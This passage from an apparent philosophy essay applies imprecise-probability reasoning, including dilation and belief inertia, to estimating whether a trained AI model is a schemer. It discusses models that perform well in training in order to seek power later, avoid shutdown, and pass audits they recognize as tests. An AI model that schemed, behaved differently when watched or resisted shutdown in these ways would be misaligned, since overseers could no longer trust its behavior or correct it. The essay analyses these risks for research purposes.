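| Extends beyond it in every direction | Absolute | No |
| Contains a relabeled copy, plus something extra | Weak | Yes |
| Extends beyond a relabeled copy in every direction | Strict | Yes |

Tarsney justifies symmetry by appealing to our ignorance of the agent's goals. But Bradley would require every distribution to be symmetric only if we knew the outcomes were alike. Without that knowledge, we can use only the results in the first two rows of the table.

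### Unranked options and absolute power

Tarsney proves that, even with symmetry, no ranking of positions by power can be both complete and a reliable guide to what agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and get an even lottery over the other three. A second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An easy-to-please agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, prefers the first position because it can rule out the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

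Distributions that meet Tarsney's conditions can put nearly all their weight on agents of either kind. The probability that the agent chooses the first position can therefore range from almost 0 to almost 1. To predict the choice, we would need to know something about how the agent got its goals.

Tarsney's conclusion is stronger for absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than this for any agent, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of dominating the world than about agents that have many rivals and lose a lot by seeking power.

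Suppose an agent can either accept an even lottery over twenty outcomes or try to seize absolute power. If it succeeds, it gets its favorite outcome, which it values at 1, and if it fails, it gets its least favorite, which it values at 0. The expected utility of the attempt is then the probability of success, while that of the lottery is the agent's average utility over the twenty outcomes, which can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95. Every agent will make the attempt if success is more than 95 percent likely, and none will if it is less than 5 percent likely. In between, the choice depends on the agent's average utility, which Tarsney's conditions leave open.

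### From seeking power to scheming

A model can value power without scheming for it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how valuing power can lead to scheming. A power-seeking model expects its supervisors to penalize bad behavior, so it behaves well and gets high reward, which reinforces the goals that led it to behave well. When it notices that training has ended, it seeks power more openly. For this to happen, the model has to care about what happens after training, and performing well during training has to give it more options later.

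The model also has to expect to have the same goals later. Tarsney assumes that his agents are certain their utilities won't change, but for a model in training, whether its goals will change is one of the main uncertainties. Carlsmith imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting his brain to make him stack better. He might end up obsessed with bricks, or preferring different charities. A model that expects its goals to change in a similar way has less reason to perform well for the sake of its present ones.

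The schemer's goals must then gain enough power to make the effort worthwhile. A model too weak to escape may have to influence its successor, which must in turn influence a stronger one, with humans monitoring each stage. Some alternative stories avoid this problem, such as one in which the model wants AIs in general to have power, whatever their goals. But Carlsmith notes that such stories constrain a schemer's goals fairly strongly, which weakens the argument that a wide variety of goals lead to scheming.

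### What selection for high reward does to symmetry

The counting argument concerns models that get high reward, and selecting for high reward can destroy the symmetry that power-seeking theorems rely on. Suppose a model ranks coins, paperclips and staples, and all six rankings are equally probable at first. The model must choose between a position that guarantees coins and one that lets it pick paperclips or staples. It will choose the second with probability 2/3, because four of the six rankings put paperclips or staples first.

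Now suppose training rewards models for choosing coins over paperclips, and that each model simply acts on its ranking. Only three rankings survive:

1. coins, paperclips, staples
2. coins, staples, paperclips
3. staples, coins, paperclips

Coins are the favorite in two of the three surviving rankings, so the model now chooses the position with fewer options with probability 2/3. Swapping coins and paperclips would turn each surviving ranking into one that training has eliminated, so Proposition 3 no longer applies. Proposition 2 still applies, since it requires only that the agent not be indifferent to everything. The weak part of Proposition 1 also holds, because a larger menu that contains the smaller one is never worse. But the larger menu may be no better, because the extra option may be one that no surviving ranking puts first.

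In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) study the goals that make an agent's behavior in training optimal. They argue that we can still shuffle rewards among situations that never came up in training. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that wants the coin and one that wants to reach the end behave alike until someone moves the coin.

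Krakovna and Kramar apply this to an agent that can shut down in a new situation. If the agent cares enough about the future, shutting down is best only if the shutdown state has a higher reward than every state the agent could keep returning to. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one of those states gives a goal that favors staying on. If there are *n* of those states, each goal that favors shutdown has *n* counterparts that don't, and no two shutdown goals share a counterpart. At least *n*/(*n*+1) of the goals therefore favor staying on, which is at least 90 percent if *n* is 9. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks uniformly from the compatible goals. By the density-ratio test, avoiding shutdown remains more likely than accepting it as long as training makes no compatible goal *n* or more times as likely as another.

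The proof assumes that no situation from training is reachable from the new one, and that shuffling rewards outside training leaves a goal compatible with training. The second assumption is doubtful for schemers, because what happens after training is their whole reason for performing well. For example, a model might perform well because deployment will let it make paperclips, while failure would get it shut down. If we swap the values it places on paperclips and shutdown, failing will serve its new goal better, so that goal will not earn high reward in training.

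Treating paperclips and staples as interchangeable goals is safer, since a model with either goal could have the same reason to cooperate with training. But symmetry among schemers' goals doesn't determine how probable scheming is. For that, we would need symmetry between goals that end with the episode and goals that extend beyond it, at least before selection for reward begins, and we would need training to only remove goals that score badly. Our ignorance of which goal a model has doesn't justify either assumption.

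### Random desires without a general taste for power

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also asks what we could predict about an agent with randomly selected desires, and finds less support for power-seeking. He assumes that we expect the agent to value every possible world equally, that its value for each world is as likely to fall a given distance above that expectation as below it, and that its values for different worlds are independent. If the agent makes a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one, because the difference in their expected utilities is a sum of independent terms and is distributed symmetrically around zero.

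These assumptions are stronger than Tarsney's. Suppose an agent chooses between getting coins for certain and a 50-50 gamble between paperclips and staples. Gallow's assumptions give each option a probability of exactly 1/2. Under Tarsney's, the probability of taking the coins can range from about 1/3 to about 2/3, depending on how the agent values its middle-ranked outcome. Gallow's exact answer therefore comes from the assumption that good and bad surprises are equally likely, which ignorance alone doesn't seem to justify.

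Two of the three biases Gallow finds concern chance and later choices. If the agent's values follow normal distributions with the same spread, it is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act with many possible results averages good and bad ones, while an act with one sure result is more likely to be very good or very bad. The agent also tends to make choices that lead to more choices later. If it can take one prize today or wait and choose among several tomorrow, it will probably wait, because today's prize is unlikely to be the best of them all.

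However, more choices don't necessarily mean more safety. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it survives. An agent that chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play, because most of the possible plans begin with playing.

His third bias, toward keeping one's present desires, matters most for scheming. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to get one particular prize. It may also care whether its desires change, so there are three worlds to compare. If their values come from the same distribution, the better of the two worlds in which it keeps its desires is better than the third with probability 2/3. This somewhat supports goal-guarding as a motive, but it doesn't show that good performance would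 protect a model's goals.

Gallow also proves that, when there are *n* acts and the agent can care about which one it performs, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. This gives scheming a minimum probability, but the minimum depends on how we divide up the model's possible plans. If the model can perform well and seek power later, perform well throughout, or perform badly, each plan has a probability of at least 25 percent. If we divide performing badly into two plans, the minimum falls to 12.5 percent.

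Gallow also warns that the usefulness of power doesn't by itself make an agent likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the risk of failure. He also complains that the value of power is trivial on some definitions. Tarsney agrees that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary but points out what follows from them. If a position is more powerful in the sense of Proposition 2, every agent with real preferences will accept some risk to reach it. To apply this to scheming, we would need to know whether the risk they would accept is as large as the one a schemer takes.

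### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that fears of catastrophe are supported only if agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. It isn't enough that they would find power useful, or even that they would pursue it. He would find more money useful, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He objects that the theorems mostly show that agents keep their options open or avoid shutdown, which is a different premise from the one the argument needs.

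This objection is weaker against scheming. A schemer has to perform well in order to gain power later, but it needn't want enough power to disempower everyone. Thorstad also objects that the theorems combine agents clever enough to defeat humanity with models of decision-making too simple for human beings. Tarsney's agents avoid part of this problem because they can value final outcomes in any way, including morally, but they still maximize expected utility.

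Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops a more damaging objection. The theorem he discusses, by Turner and colleagues, implies that agents tend to avoid shutdown because it leads to no other states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to go there, which would make the danger easy to solve. Replying that a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same means giving up the state counting that the theorem relies on.

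Dreamland raises the same difficulty as splitting reward seeking into twelve goals. A defender of the theorems could count only differences that matter to the agent, but that requires knowing the agent's goals, and the theorems were supposed to work without that knowledge. The difficulty doesn't affect comparisons based on inclusion, because they don't involve counting.

Thorstad's other main objection is that we can learn little about what an actual agent will do by shuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Only 6 of the 24 ways to assign those values to the four acts rank helping first, so most favor a crime. But his preference for helping isn't luck, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. He thinks the same could be true of an AI with a reasonable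 capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training. In terms of credal sets, he denies that the set should contain only symmetric distributions.

Krakovna and Kramar's method answers part of this, because they shuffle only the values that training left untested. Someone could also reply that training, unlike Thorstad's upbringing, may shape only behavior and not wants. Thorstad reports that he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right moral reasons. That is evidence that the model understands morality, but a schemer would have good reason to give the same answer. Thorstad acknowledges that a system hoping to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us.

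The reply gives us a reason to keep measures on which good training produces good motives, alongside those on which it produces only good behavior, but it doesn't restore symmetry. With both kinds in the set, neither "scheming is more probable than honest good performance" nor its opposite holds under every measure.

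## Can new evidence make the interval wider?

For someone with a set of measures, testing the model can widen the interval for scheming whether the model passes or fails. Seidenfeld and Wasserman call this effect dilation. They published the first systematic study of it in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993), and reviewed and extended their results in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994). With a single measure, a test result may raise or lower the probability of scheming, but the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is, average out to the probability before the test.

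A test dilates a claim *A* if, for every result *E* that the test could give,

lower probability of *A* given *E* < lower probability of *A*, and
upper probability of *A* given *E* > upper probability of *A*.

The old interval then lies strictly inside the new one, whichever outcome is observed. Wasserman and Seidenfeld call this strict dilation. They also use a looser version, in which one end of the interval may stay the same.

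### Two tosses of a coin

In their example, we toss a coin twice. Each toss lands heads with a probability of exactly 1/2, but we know nothing about how the tosses are related, so the credal set contains every measure that gives each toss 1/2. Let β be the probability that both land heads, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second is β divided by 1/2, or 2β. If the first lands tails, it is 1 − 2β.

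| How the tosses are related | β | Second toss heads, after heads | Second toss heads, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opposite | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Independent | 1/4 | 50% | 50% |
| Always the same | 1/2 | 100% | 0% |

Before the first toss, every measure in the set gives heads on the second toss a probability of 1/2. Afterward, the interval runs from 0 to 1 whichever way the first toss landed, because the same result raises the probability under some measures and lowers it under others.

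An ordinary coin, whose tosses we know are independent, can also cause dilation. Stewart and Nielsen's *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* contains a case that we can adapt to scheming. Take the two measures from the sixteen-goal example, which give scheming probabilities of 25 and 75 percent, and toss a fair coin that is independent of the model's goals under both measures. Say that the coin "matches" the model if it lands heads and the model is a schemer, or if it lands tails and the model isn't. Both measures give a match a probability of exactly 1/2. Once we see heads, a match means that the model is a schemer, so the interval for a match becomes 25 to 75 percent. Tails gives the same interval.

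Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove more generally that if a claim's probability is an interval strictly between 0 and 1, and we have independent coins to toss, we can construct another claim that a toss dilates. But nobody needs to know whether a coin matches a model, and the toss doesn't change the interval for scheming itself. The practical question is whether the tests developers would run dilate the claims they care about.

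### Which sets dilate?

Suppose a test has two possible results and the credal set includes every mixture of its members. Seidenfeld and Wasserman show that the test can dilate a claim's interval only if the result and the claim are independent under some member. If a result dilates the interval, it must lower the claim's probability under one member and raise it under another. As we mix more of the second member into the first, the dependence changes continuously from negative to positive, so the result and the claim are independent under some mixture. In the matching example, the toss and the match are dependent under both original measures but independent under their even mixture.

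So a test can't dilate the interval for scheming if a pass lowers the probability of scheming under every measure in the set. It also can't if the result is irrelevant to scheming under every measure, because then the interval doesn't change.

However, disagreement about direction doesn't guarantee dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler proposed an exact test for dilation in *Demystifying Dilation*. For every possible result, the members that give the claim almost the lowest probability after that result must treat it as evidence against the claim, and those that give the claim almost the highest probability must treat it as evidence for the claim. Nielsen and Stewart (2021) show in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* that every case of dilation passes this test, but some cases without dilation pass it too. Their counterexample uses two measures and their mixtures. If the claim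 is scheming, the probabilities are as follows.

| | First measure | Second measure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 62.5% | 25% | 25% to 62.5% |
| After result 1 | 27% | 83% | 27% to 83% |
| After result 2 | 92% | 6% | 6% to 92% |

Each result raises the probability under some measures and lowers it under others, as the proposed test requires. But the lower end of the interval rises from 25 to 27 percent after result 1, so there is no dilation. Nielsen and Stewart trace the error to one step in the proof. That step requires a measure whose probability after the result is close to the bound, but the proof supplies one whose probability before the result is close to it. Pedersen and Wheeler's 2015 refinement of the test fails on the same example.

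The interval in this example was wide to begin with, so a member's probability could change a great deal and still fall inside it. For sets built from two measures, Wasserman and Seidenfeld find that dilation requires the uncertainty about the direction of the evidence to be large relative to the uncertainty about the claim. When every member gives the claim the same prior probability, any disagreement about direction is large enough, provided that some members count each possible result as evidence for the claim and others count it as evidence against.

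The shape of the credal set also affects whether new evidence widens the interval. To apply the contamination and density-ratio classes to a test, we need a baseline over pairs of a goal and a test result. Suppose the baseline gives scheming a probability of 90 percent (*R* = 9), gives each of two results 50 percent, and treats the result as independent of the goal.

| Set | Scheming before the test | Scheming after either result |
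|---|---|---|
| Contamination class, ε = 20% | 72% to 92% | 60% to 93% |
| Density-ratio class, *k* = 3 | 75% to 96% | 75% to 96% |

Learning the result eliminates half of the baseline's weight. But the unknown measure in the contamination class may have put all its weight on the result we saw, in which case it loses nothing, and its share grows from 20 percent to a third. This is the same mechanism that made the class nearly vacuous when we applied ε before selecting for high reward. If the baseline gives a result probability *p*, the interval after that result has a width of

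ε / ((1−ε)*p* + ε).

At ε = 20 percent, a result to which the baseline gave only 1 percent leaves an interval 96 points wide.

A contamination class avoids dilation if the baseline connects the result to the claim strongly enough, but its interval can still widen after every result. Wasserman and Seidenfeld give the exact threshold, which is low in our example. If the baseline probability of scheming is 92 percent after one result and 88 percent after the other, the intervals are 61 to 95 percent and 59 to 92 percent. This isn't strict dilation, because the second interval has the same upper end as the original. But both intervals are about 33 points wide, compared with 20 before the test.

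Density-ratio classes never dilate. The formulas for their intervals still apply after a result if we replace *R* with the baseline's new odds of scheming, so both ends rise when those odds rise and fall when they fall. At least one end therefore stays where it is or moves inward after each result. The baseline is a single measure, so its probability of scheming can't rise after every result or fall after every result, and the same is true of each end of the interval.

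Wasserman and Seidenfeld also show that this immunity is rare. Their theorem covers neighborhoods of the uniform measure on the numbers from 0 to 1 that are closed and convex, have bounded densities, and contain every rearrangement of each density in them. Among these, only the density-ratio classes never dilate anything, and they are immune however large *k* is. Making another kind of neighborhood smaller doesn't make it immune unless it shrinks to a single measure.

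This property is attractive, but it isn't a reason to believe that a density-ratio class is right. In this setting, *k* also limits how far the audit's pass probabilities can depart from the baseline. For example, if the baseline gives equal weight to schemers who pass and schemers who fail, then with *k* = 3 every member of the class gives a schemer at most a three-quarters chance of passing. Someone who thinks schemers might almost always pass needs a larger *k* or a different baseline.

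### An audit that could point either way

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of scheming is exactly 50 percent before an audit. A schemer passes the audit with a probability between 50 and 99 percent, and a non-schemer passes with a probability between 90 and 99 percent. We know nothing more about either rate, so the credal set contains every combination. Here are three of its members:

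| Schemers pass | Non-schemers pass | Scheming after a pass | Scheming after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 34% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |

The first and last members set the ends of the interval. The probability of scheming is between 34 and 52 percent after a pass, and between 9 and 98 percent after a failure. The audit therefore dilates the claim that the model is a schemer. A failure leaves us knowing almost nothing about whether the claim is true, although most people would take that result as a serious warning.

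The likelihood ratio explains this. It is the probability of a result if the model is a schemer, divided by the probability of that result if it is not. The ratio can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.1 for a pass, and from 0.1 to 50 for a failure. Both ranges include values above and below 1, so neither result clearly favors scheming or its absence.

Starting with a wider prior interval doesn't stop it from widening further if the pass rates can still take any values in their ranges. If the prior probability of scheming is 25 to 75 percent, it becomes 14 to 77 percent after a pass and 3 to 99 percent after a failure. In Nielsen and Stewart's example, each measure had its own likelihood ratio. Here the set also includes measures that combine the lowest prior with the likelihood ratio least favorable to scheming, and the highest prior with the most favorable one.

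The ranges may come from our ignorance about goals. Perhaps a schemer that wants paperclips would give itself away half the time and one that wants staples almost never would, and we don't know which goal SGD is more likely to produce. A theorem by Wasserman and Seidenfeld covers the case where we know the exact probability of each class but nothing about how it is spread within the class. With two classes, the test dilates the probability of each class if and only if, for every result, the two classes' ranges of likelihoods overlap at more than a single point. The audit meets this condition because the range of 90 to 99 percent lies within the range of 50 to 99 percent.

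Dividing the classes more finely can reduce the problem if we know the probability of each new class. Their example is a coin whose chance of heads could be anything. If we divide the possible chances into ten equal ranges, each with a probability of 1/10, and know nothing about where in a range the chance lies, then by their condition a toss dilates only the two middle ranges. With a hundred ranges, a toss still dilates only two, each with a probability of 1 percent. In the audit, the corresponding information would be how schemers are distributed by their ability to hide, which would be more useful than a more exact figure for the proportion of schemers.

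Repeating the audit may widen the interval further. Suppose that a model passes ten audits in a row, and that under each measure in the set the results are independent once we know whether the model is a schemer. The likelihood ratios multiply, and the interval becomes 0.1 to 72 percent. A developer could describe the same record as strong evidence that the model is safe or as mild evidence that it is a very good schemer. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in certain statistical models dilation persists however much data accumulates, so we can't assume that more tests of the same kind will eventually remove it.

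But dilation doesn't necessarily mean that the members disagree more overall. Stewart and Nielsen measure overall disagreement by the largest gap between any two members' probabilities for any claim. In their coin example, this gap is 80 percentage points both before and after the toss. The members already disagreed that much about something else, and the toss moved the disagreement to the claim about matching. In his comments on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis similarly suggests that dilation reveals uncertainty that was there all along.

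In the audit, the largest gap before the test is 29 points, even though every member gives scheming 50 percent. Some of the disagreement is about whether the model is a schemer and would fail, which has a probability between 0.5 and 25 percent. A pass reduces the largest gap to 19 points, which fits Goutis's explanation well, but a failure increases it to 89. The gap grows after a failure because failures are rare under every member, with a probability between 1 and 30 percent, and small differences in the probabilities of rare events become large when one of those events occurs.

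### Do schemers pass audits less often?

If we can agree that schemers pass the audit no more often than non-schemers, the audit stops dilating the interval under the stricter definition. This assumption excludes the last row of the table and every other member of the set in which schemers have the higher pass rate. The probability of scheming is then 34 to 50 percent after a pass and 50 to 98 percent after a failure. Both intervals still include 50 percent because the set still contains members with equal pass rates, so the audit still dilates the interval under the looser definition. If we can also agree that schemers pass at least five percentage points less often, the probability is 34 to 49 percent after a pass and 60 to 98 percent after a failure.

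These intervals are still wider than the single number we started with, but the same result now raises the probability of scheming under every measure in the set. For this, we only need to know which pass rate is higher, not what either rate is.

Schemers could fail the audit less often than non-schemers, even though it is designed to catch them, because they have a strong reason to pass. Non-schemers can fail for reasons unrelated to scheming. For example, a mis-generalized model may behave strangely in an unusual test, and a reward-on-the-episode seeker may exploit a flaw in the audit's scoring. Whether schemers do better than these models depends partly on whether they can tell that they are being audited.

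Suppose a schemer passes 99 percent of the audits it recognizes and 50 percent of those it doesn't. If it recognizes a fraction *r* of all audits, its pass rate is 50 percent plus *r* times 49 points. It passes more often than non-schemers once *r* exceeds about 82 percent if non-schemers pass 90 percent of the time, or about 92 percent if they pass 95 percent of the time. To justify the agreement, we would have to show that *r* is below the relevant threshold.

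*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested how well models could distinguish evaluations from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of models acting as agents than on ordinary chats.

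The score of 0.83 means, roughly, that the model would rate a random evaluation as more likely to be a test than a random real interaction 83 percent of the time. It isn't an estimate of *r*. The models were also answering a direct question about transcripts, and a model may not make that assessment unprompted during an audit. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that *r* is low, and more capable models have appeared since.

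Recognizing a test matters only if it changes a model's behavior. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, when they are aware that they might be in a test. The models often mentioned this possibility in their written reasoning.

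Neither experiment compared schemers with non-schemers, since nobody knew which of the models, if any, were schemers. A model with no long-term plans might also behave better when it thinks someone is watching, which would raise both pass rates. So the findings don't show that schemers pass more often, but they are a reason to keep the members on which schemers pass more often, at least for audits that a model could recognize and whose result depends on how it chooses to behave.

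The agreement is easier to defend for audits that models can't distinguish from ordinary use, or that examine a model's internal activations as well as its behavior. Developers could check part of it by training models to scheme and then auditing them. If those models fail more often than ordinary ones, that supports the agreement, although schemers that arise by accident might be better at hiding.

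### Does dilation refute imprecise credences?

The philosopher Roger White thinks dilation shows a problem with imprecise credences in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument as a puzzle about a painted coin. Someone chooses a proposition X that you know nothing about. They write whichever of X and not-X is true on the heads side of a fair coin, and the false one on the tails side. They paint over the coin so you can't tell which side is heads, then toss it in front of you. It lands with X facing up.

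Before the toss, your credence in heads should be exactly 1/2. After the coin lands with X facing up, you know that it landed heads if and only if X is true. If your credence in X covers the whole range from 0 to 1, your credence in heads must now cover that range too. You would have the same interval if the coin had landed with not-X facing up.

White objects that seeing X on a coin should be irrelevant to whether it landed heads, since you have no idea whether X is true. He also appeals to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires your credence now to match the credence you expect to have later. Before the toss, you know that your credence in heads will soon run from 0 to 1, so Reflection requires it to do so already, even though you know that the coin is fair. In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that the account of imprecise credence that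 Joyce defends can lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with Reflection. Defenders of imprecise credences then have to find a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept that credences in White's case should be precise.

In reply to the first objection, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the side facing up is irrelevant only for someone who gives X a probability of exactly 1/2. For someone nearly certain of X, seeing X is excellent evidence of heads. If you are unsure which of these people to agree with, you are also unsure how seeing X should change your confidence in heads.

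The encyclopedia answers the Reflection argument by applying its warning against identifying a belief with its interval, and cites Joyce among others for this answer. Each member of the set satisfies Reflection, because its probability for heads before the toss is the average of its probabilities after the two results. The sets after the two results also differ, even though both give heads an interval from 0 to 1. Every member of one set gives probability 1 to X facing up, while every member of the other gives it probability 0.

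This reply works for the audit too. The member on which schemers pass 50 percent of the time and non-schemers pass 99 percent assigns a pass a probability of 74.5 percent. Its probability of scheming would be 34 percent after a pass and 98 percent after a failure, which average to 50 percent when weighted by the probability of each result. White's objections are also weaker here than for the painted coin. An audit result is plainly relevant to scheming, so it isn't strange that it changes our beliefs. And because a pass and a failure lead to different intervals, we can't say in advance which interval we will have. We do know that it will include everything from 34 to 52 percent, and a critic could ask why we don't adopt at least that much imprecision now. The reply is again that, on each member, the expected change in its own probability is zero.

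Pedersen and Wheeler argue that the most striking examples of dilation depend on an ambiguity about independence. Two events are fully independent if every measure in the set treats them as independent, and in that case learning one can't dilate the interval for the other. A weaker condition is that learning one event leaves the interval for the other unchanged. The two conditions are equivalent for a single measure but not for a set, because the measures' probabilities can move in opposite directions while the ends of the interval stay the same. Someone who finds it absurd that the painted coin could affect our credence in heads is assuming full independence, which isn't part of the puzzle.

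Their diagnosis explains why the interval dilates in the audit case, where we don't know how the result is connected to scheming. But it gives us no way to use the result. If we knew that passing was fully independent of scheming, the interval would not dilate, but the audit would give us no evidence about scheming.

Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* considers two ways to avoid or reduce dilation: changing the updating rule and allowing only credal sets that can't dilate. We can try both on the audit.

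The philosopher Henry Kyburg's theory, as Pedersen and Wheeler describe it, avoids dilation by always using the most precise estimate available. Applied to the audit, it would seem to keep the probability of scheming at 50 percent even after a failure. That could mean ignoring strong evidence, since some members make a failure fifty times as probable for a schemer.

A different rule would discard members that made the observed result very improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this as a way to handle intervals that evidence fails to change. Suppose we respond to a failure by dropping every member that assigned it less than a third of the highest probability any member did. The highest is 30 percent, so we keep the members that assigned a failure at least 10 percent, and the interval for scheming becomes 50 to 98 percent instead of 9 to 98. A pass eliminates no members,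 since they all assigned it at least 70 percent.

This rule removes strict dilation and gives a sensible-looking answer, but for a questionable reason. Under every measure in the set, non-schemers fail at most 10 percent of the time, so a measure can make failure fairly common only if schemers fail often. The rule therefore eliminates every measure under which schemers pass more often than non-schemers. One failure by one model is weak evidence that schemers are no better at passing, and a cutoff of a tenth instead of a third would have kept many of those measures.

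Suppose instead that we allow only density-ratio classes, with *k* equal to 2 and a baseline that gives scheming a probability of 50 percent. Schemers pass the audit 90 percent of the time and non-schemers 95 percent. Before the audit, the interval for scheming is 33 to 67 percent. A pass lowers both ends, to 32 and 65 percent, and a failure raises both, to 50 and 80 percent.

The measures in this class still differ in how a failure changes the probability of scheming. Under one of them, the probability falls from 64 percent before the audit to 50 percent after a failure, so the failure is evidence against scheming. Dilation doesn't occur because the interval was already wide before the audit, and because the class excludes measures that combine an extreme prior with extreme pass rates. The class also doesn't allow the pass rates to be uncertain while the probability of scheming is exactly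 50 percent.

We lose little by applying this last restriction to scheming, since nobody has good grounds for an exact prior, but we lose a lot by applying it to a coin that we know is fair. Wasserman and Seidenfeld's theorem about independent coins also implies that we can't avoid dilation for every claim without giving up intervals altogether. We could still apply the restriction only to the claims that an audit is about, but we would need evidence that the combinations of priors and pass rates it excludes are unrealistic, and the convenience of avoiding dilation isn't evidence of that.

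Wasserman and Seidenfeld note that how serious dilation is also depends on what the set represents. If its members are candidates for a true distribution, further research can rule some of them out and the dilation may disappear, but if the set represents indeterminate belief, questioning the believer further won't narrow it. The audit is mostly the first case, because how often schemers and non-schemers pass is a matter of fact. A developer who expects an audit to widen the interval could therefore measure those rates on models whose goals are known before relying on the result for a model whose goals are unknown.

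## Can evidence leave the interval unmoved?

Relevant evidence can leave a probability interval unchanged, which philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose every measure in a credal set makes a test result 1,000 times as probable for a schemer as for a non-schemer, but the measures' starting probabilities for scheming cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The result multiplies each measure's odds of scheming by 1,000, so a measure that started at 50 percent ends at 99.9 percent. But the measures that started at 0 and 1 don't move, so the interval still runs from 0 to 1.

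Removing the two measures that are certain from the outset makes almost no difference. If the remaining measures start with probabilities of scheming as close to 0 as we like, one of them started with odds of 1 to 99,000 and now gives scheming a probability of 1 percent, while others started lower and are still below 1 percent.

Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, prove that if any claim's interval runs from 0 to 1, conditioning each admissible measure separately leaves it there, provided the evidence has a lower probability above 0. For example, if every measure gives the evidence a probability of at least 10 percent, learning it can make scheming at most ten times as probable under any of them. Measures that gave scheming almost no probability therefore still give it very little, and the same reasoning applies to the absence of scheming.

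The vacuous set doesn't meet that condition, since some of its members assign the evidence zero probability, but its interval still doesn't move unless the evidence proves or refutes scheming. For any other test result, the set contains one measure that assigns probability 1 to the model being a schemer and getting that result, and another that assigns probability 1 to the model being a non-schemer and getting that result.

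### Must the set contain every compatible measure?

We could avoid inertia by excluding the stubborn measures, but Castro and Hart doubted that we have any right to exclude measures that the evidence allows. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that Joyce in particular can't exclude them. Joyce rejects single measures because they go beyond the evidence, and by that standard the set should include every measure compatible with the evidence.

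Vallinder asks what such a set would contain before any evidence arrives. Some principles constrain its members. For example, if we know that a training process produces schemers 30 percent of the time, our credence that its next model will be a schemer should be 30 percent. But this doesn't tell us how probable that frequency is. Other principles, such as deferring to experts or respecting physical symmetries, also constrain only conditional probabilities. Since nothing restricts the unconditional probabilities, the interval for every claim that could be true or false starts as 0 to 1.

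This state is very hard to escape. Learning the true frequency of schemers would narrow the interval, but we would normally estimate that frequency from a sample, and the stubborn measures prevent this. We could defer to an expert on SGD, but we would first need to know that she was an expert, and our interval for that claim also runs from 0 to 1. Someone who reached a narrow estimate by going beyond her evidence wouldn't count as an expert. Vallinder concludes that on this view the interval stays at 0 to 1 for any claim that our evidence neither proves nor refutes, which he calls global belief inertia.

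A few comparisons still hold under every admissible measure. Four heads in a row are more probable than five, and scheming can't be more probable than having a beyond-episode goal. But no study of SGD's inductive biases could narrow the interval for scheming, which seems absurd.

Joyce accepts inertia for a coin of unknown bias. He writes that "you cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", because learning requires some prior view about how the data should change your beliefs. Vallinder finds this plausible for such a coin but unacceptable for nearly everything we believe. Scheming doesn't closely resemble the coin case, since we have views about which experiments would be relevant and why.

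Joyce also mentions, without endorsing it, a way to exclude extreme measures. We could require each member's starting probability for heads to lie between, say, 10 and 90 percent, and require it to give nonzero probability to every range of possible biases. Vallinder proves that this isn't enough. Suppose a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. A measure that starts at 85 percent, and gives that starting value as much weight as 6,000 earlier tosses, ends at 80 percent. We can construct a similar measure that ends at any other value between 10 and 90 percent, so the interval never narrows.

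Vallinder suggests a different restriction, which he thinks would allow learning, but it fails for the same reason. We can describe each measure by the numbers of imaginary heads and tails it starts with, and he requires that neither number be more than *m* times the other. With *m* = 9, this only limits the starting probability to between 10 and 90 percent. It still admits the measure that ended at 80 percent, which starts with 5,100 imaginary heads and 900 imaginary tails. To allow learning, we have to limit the total number of imaginary tosses, as Bradley's λmax does.

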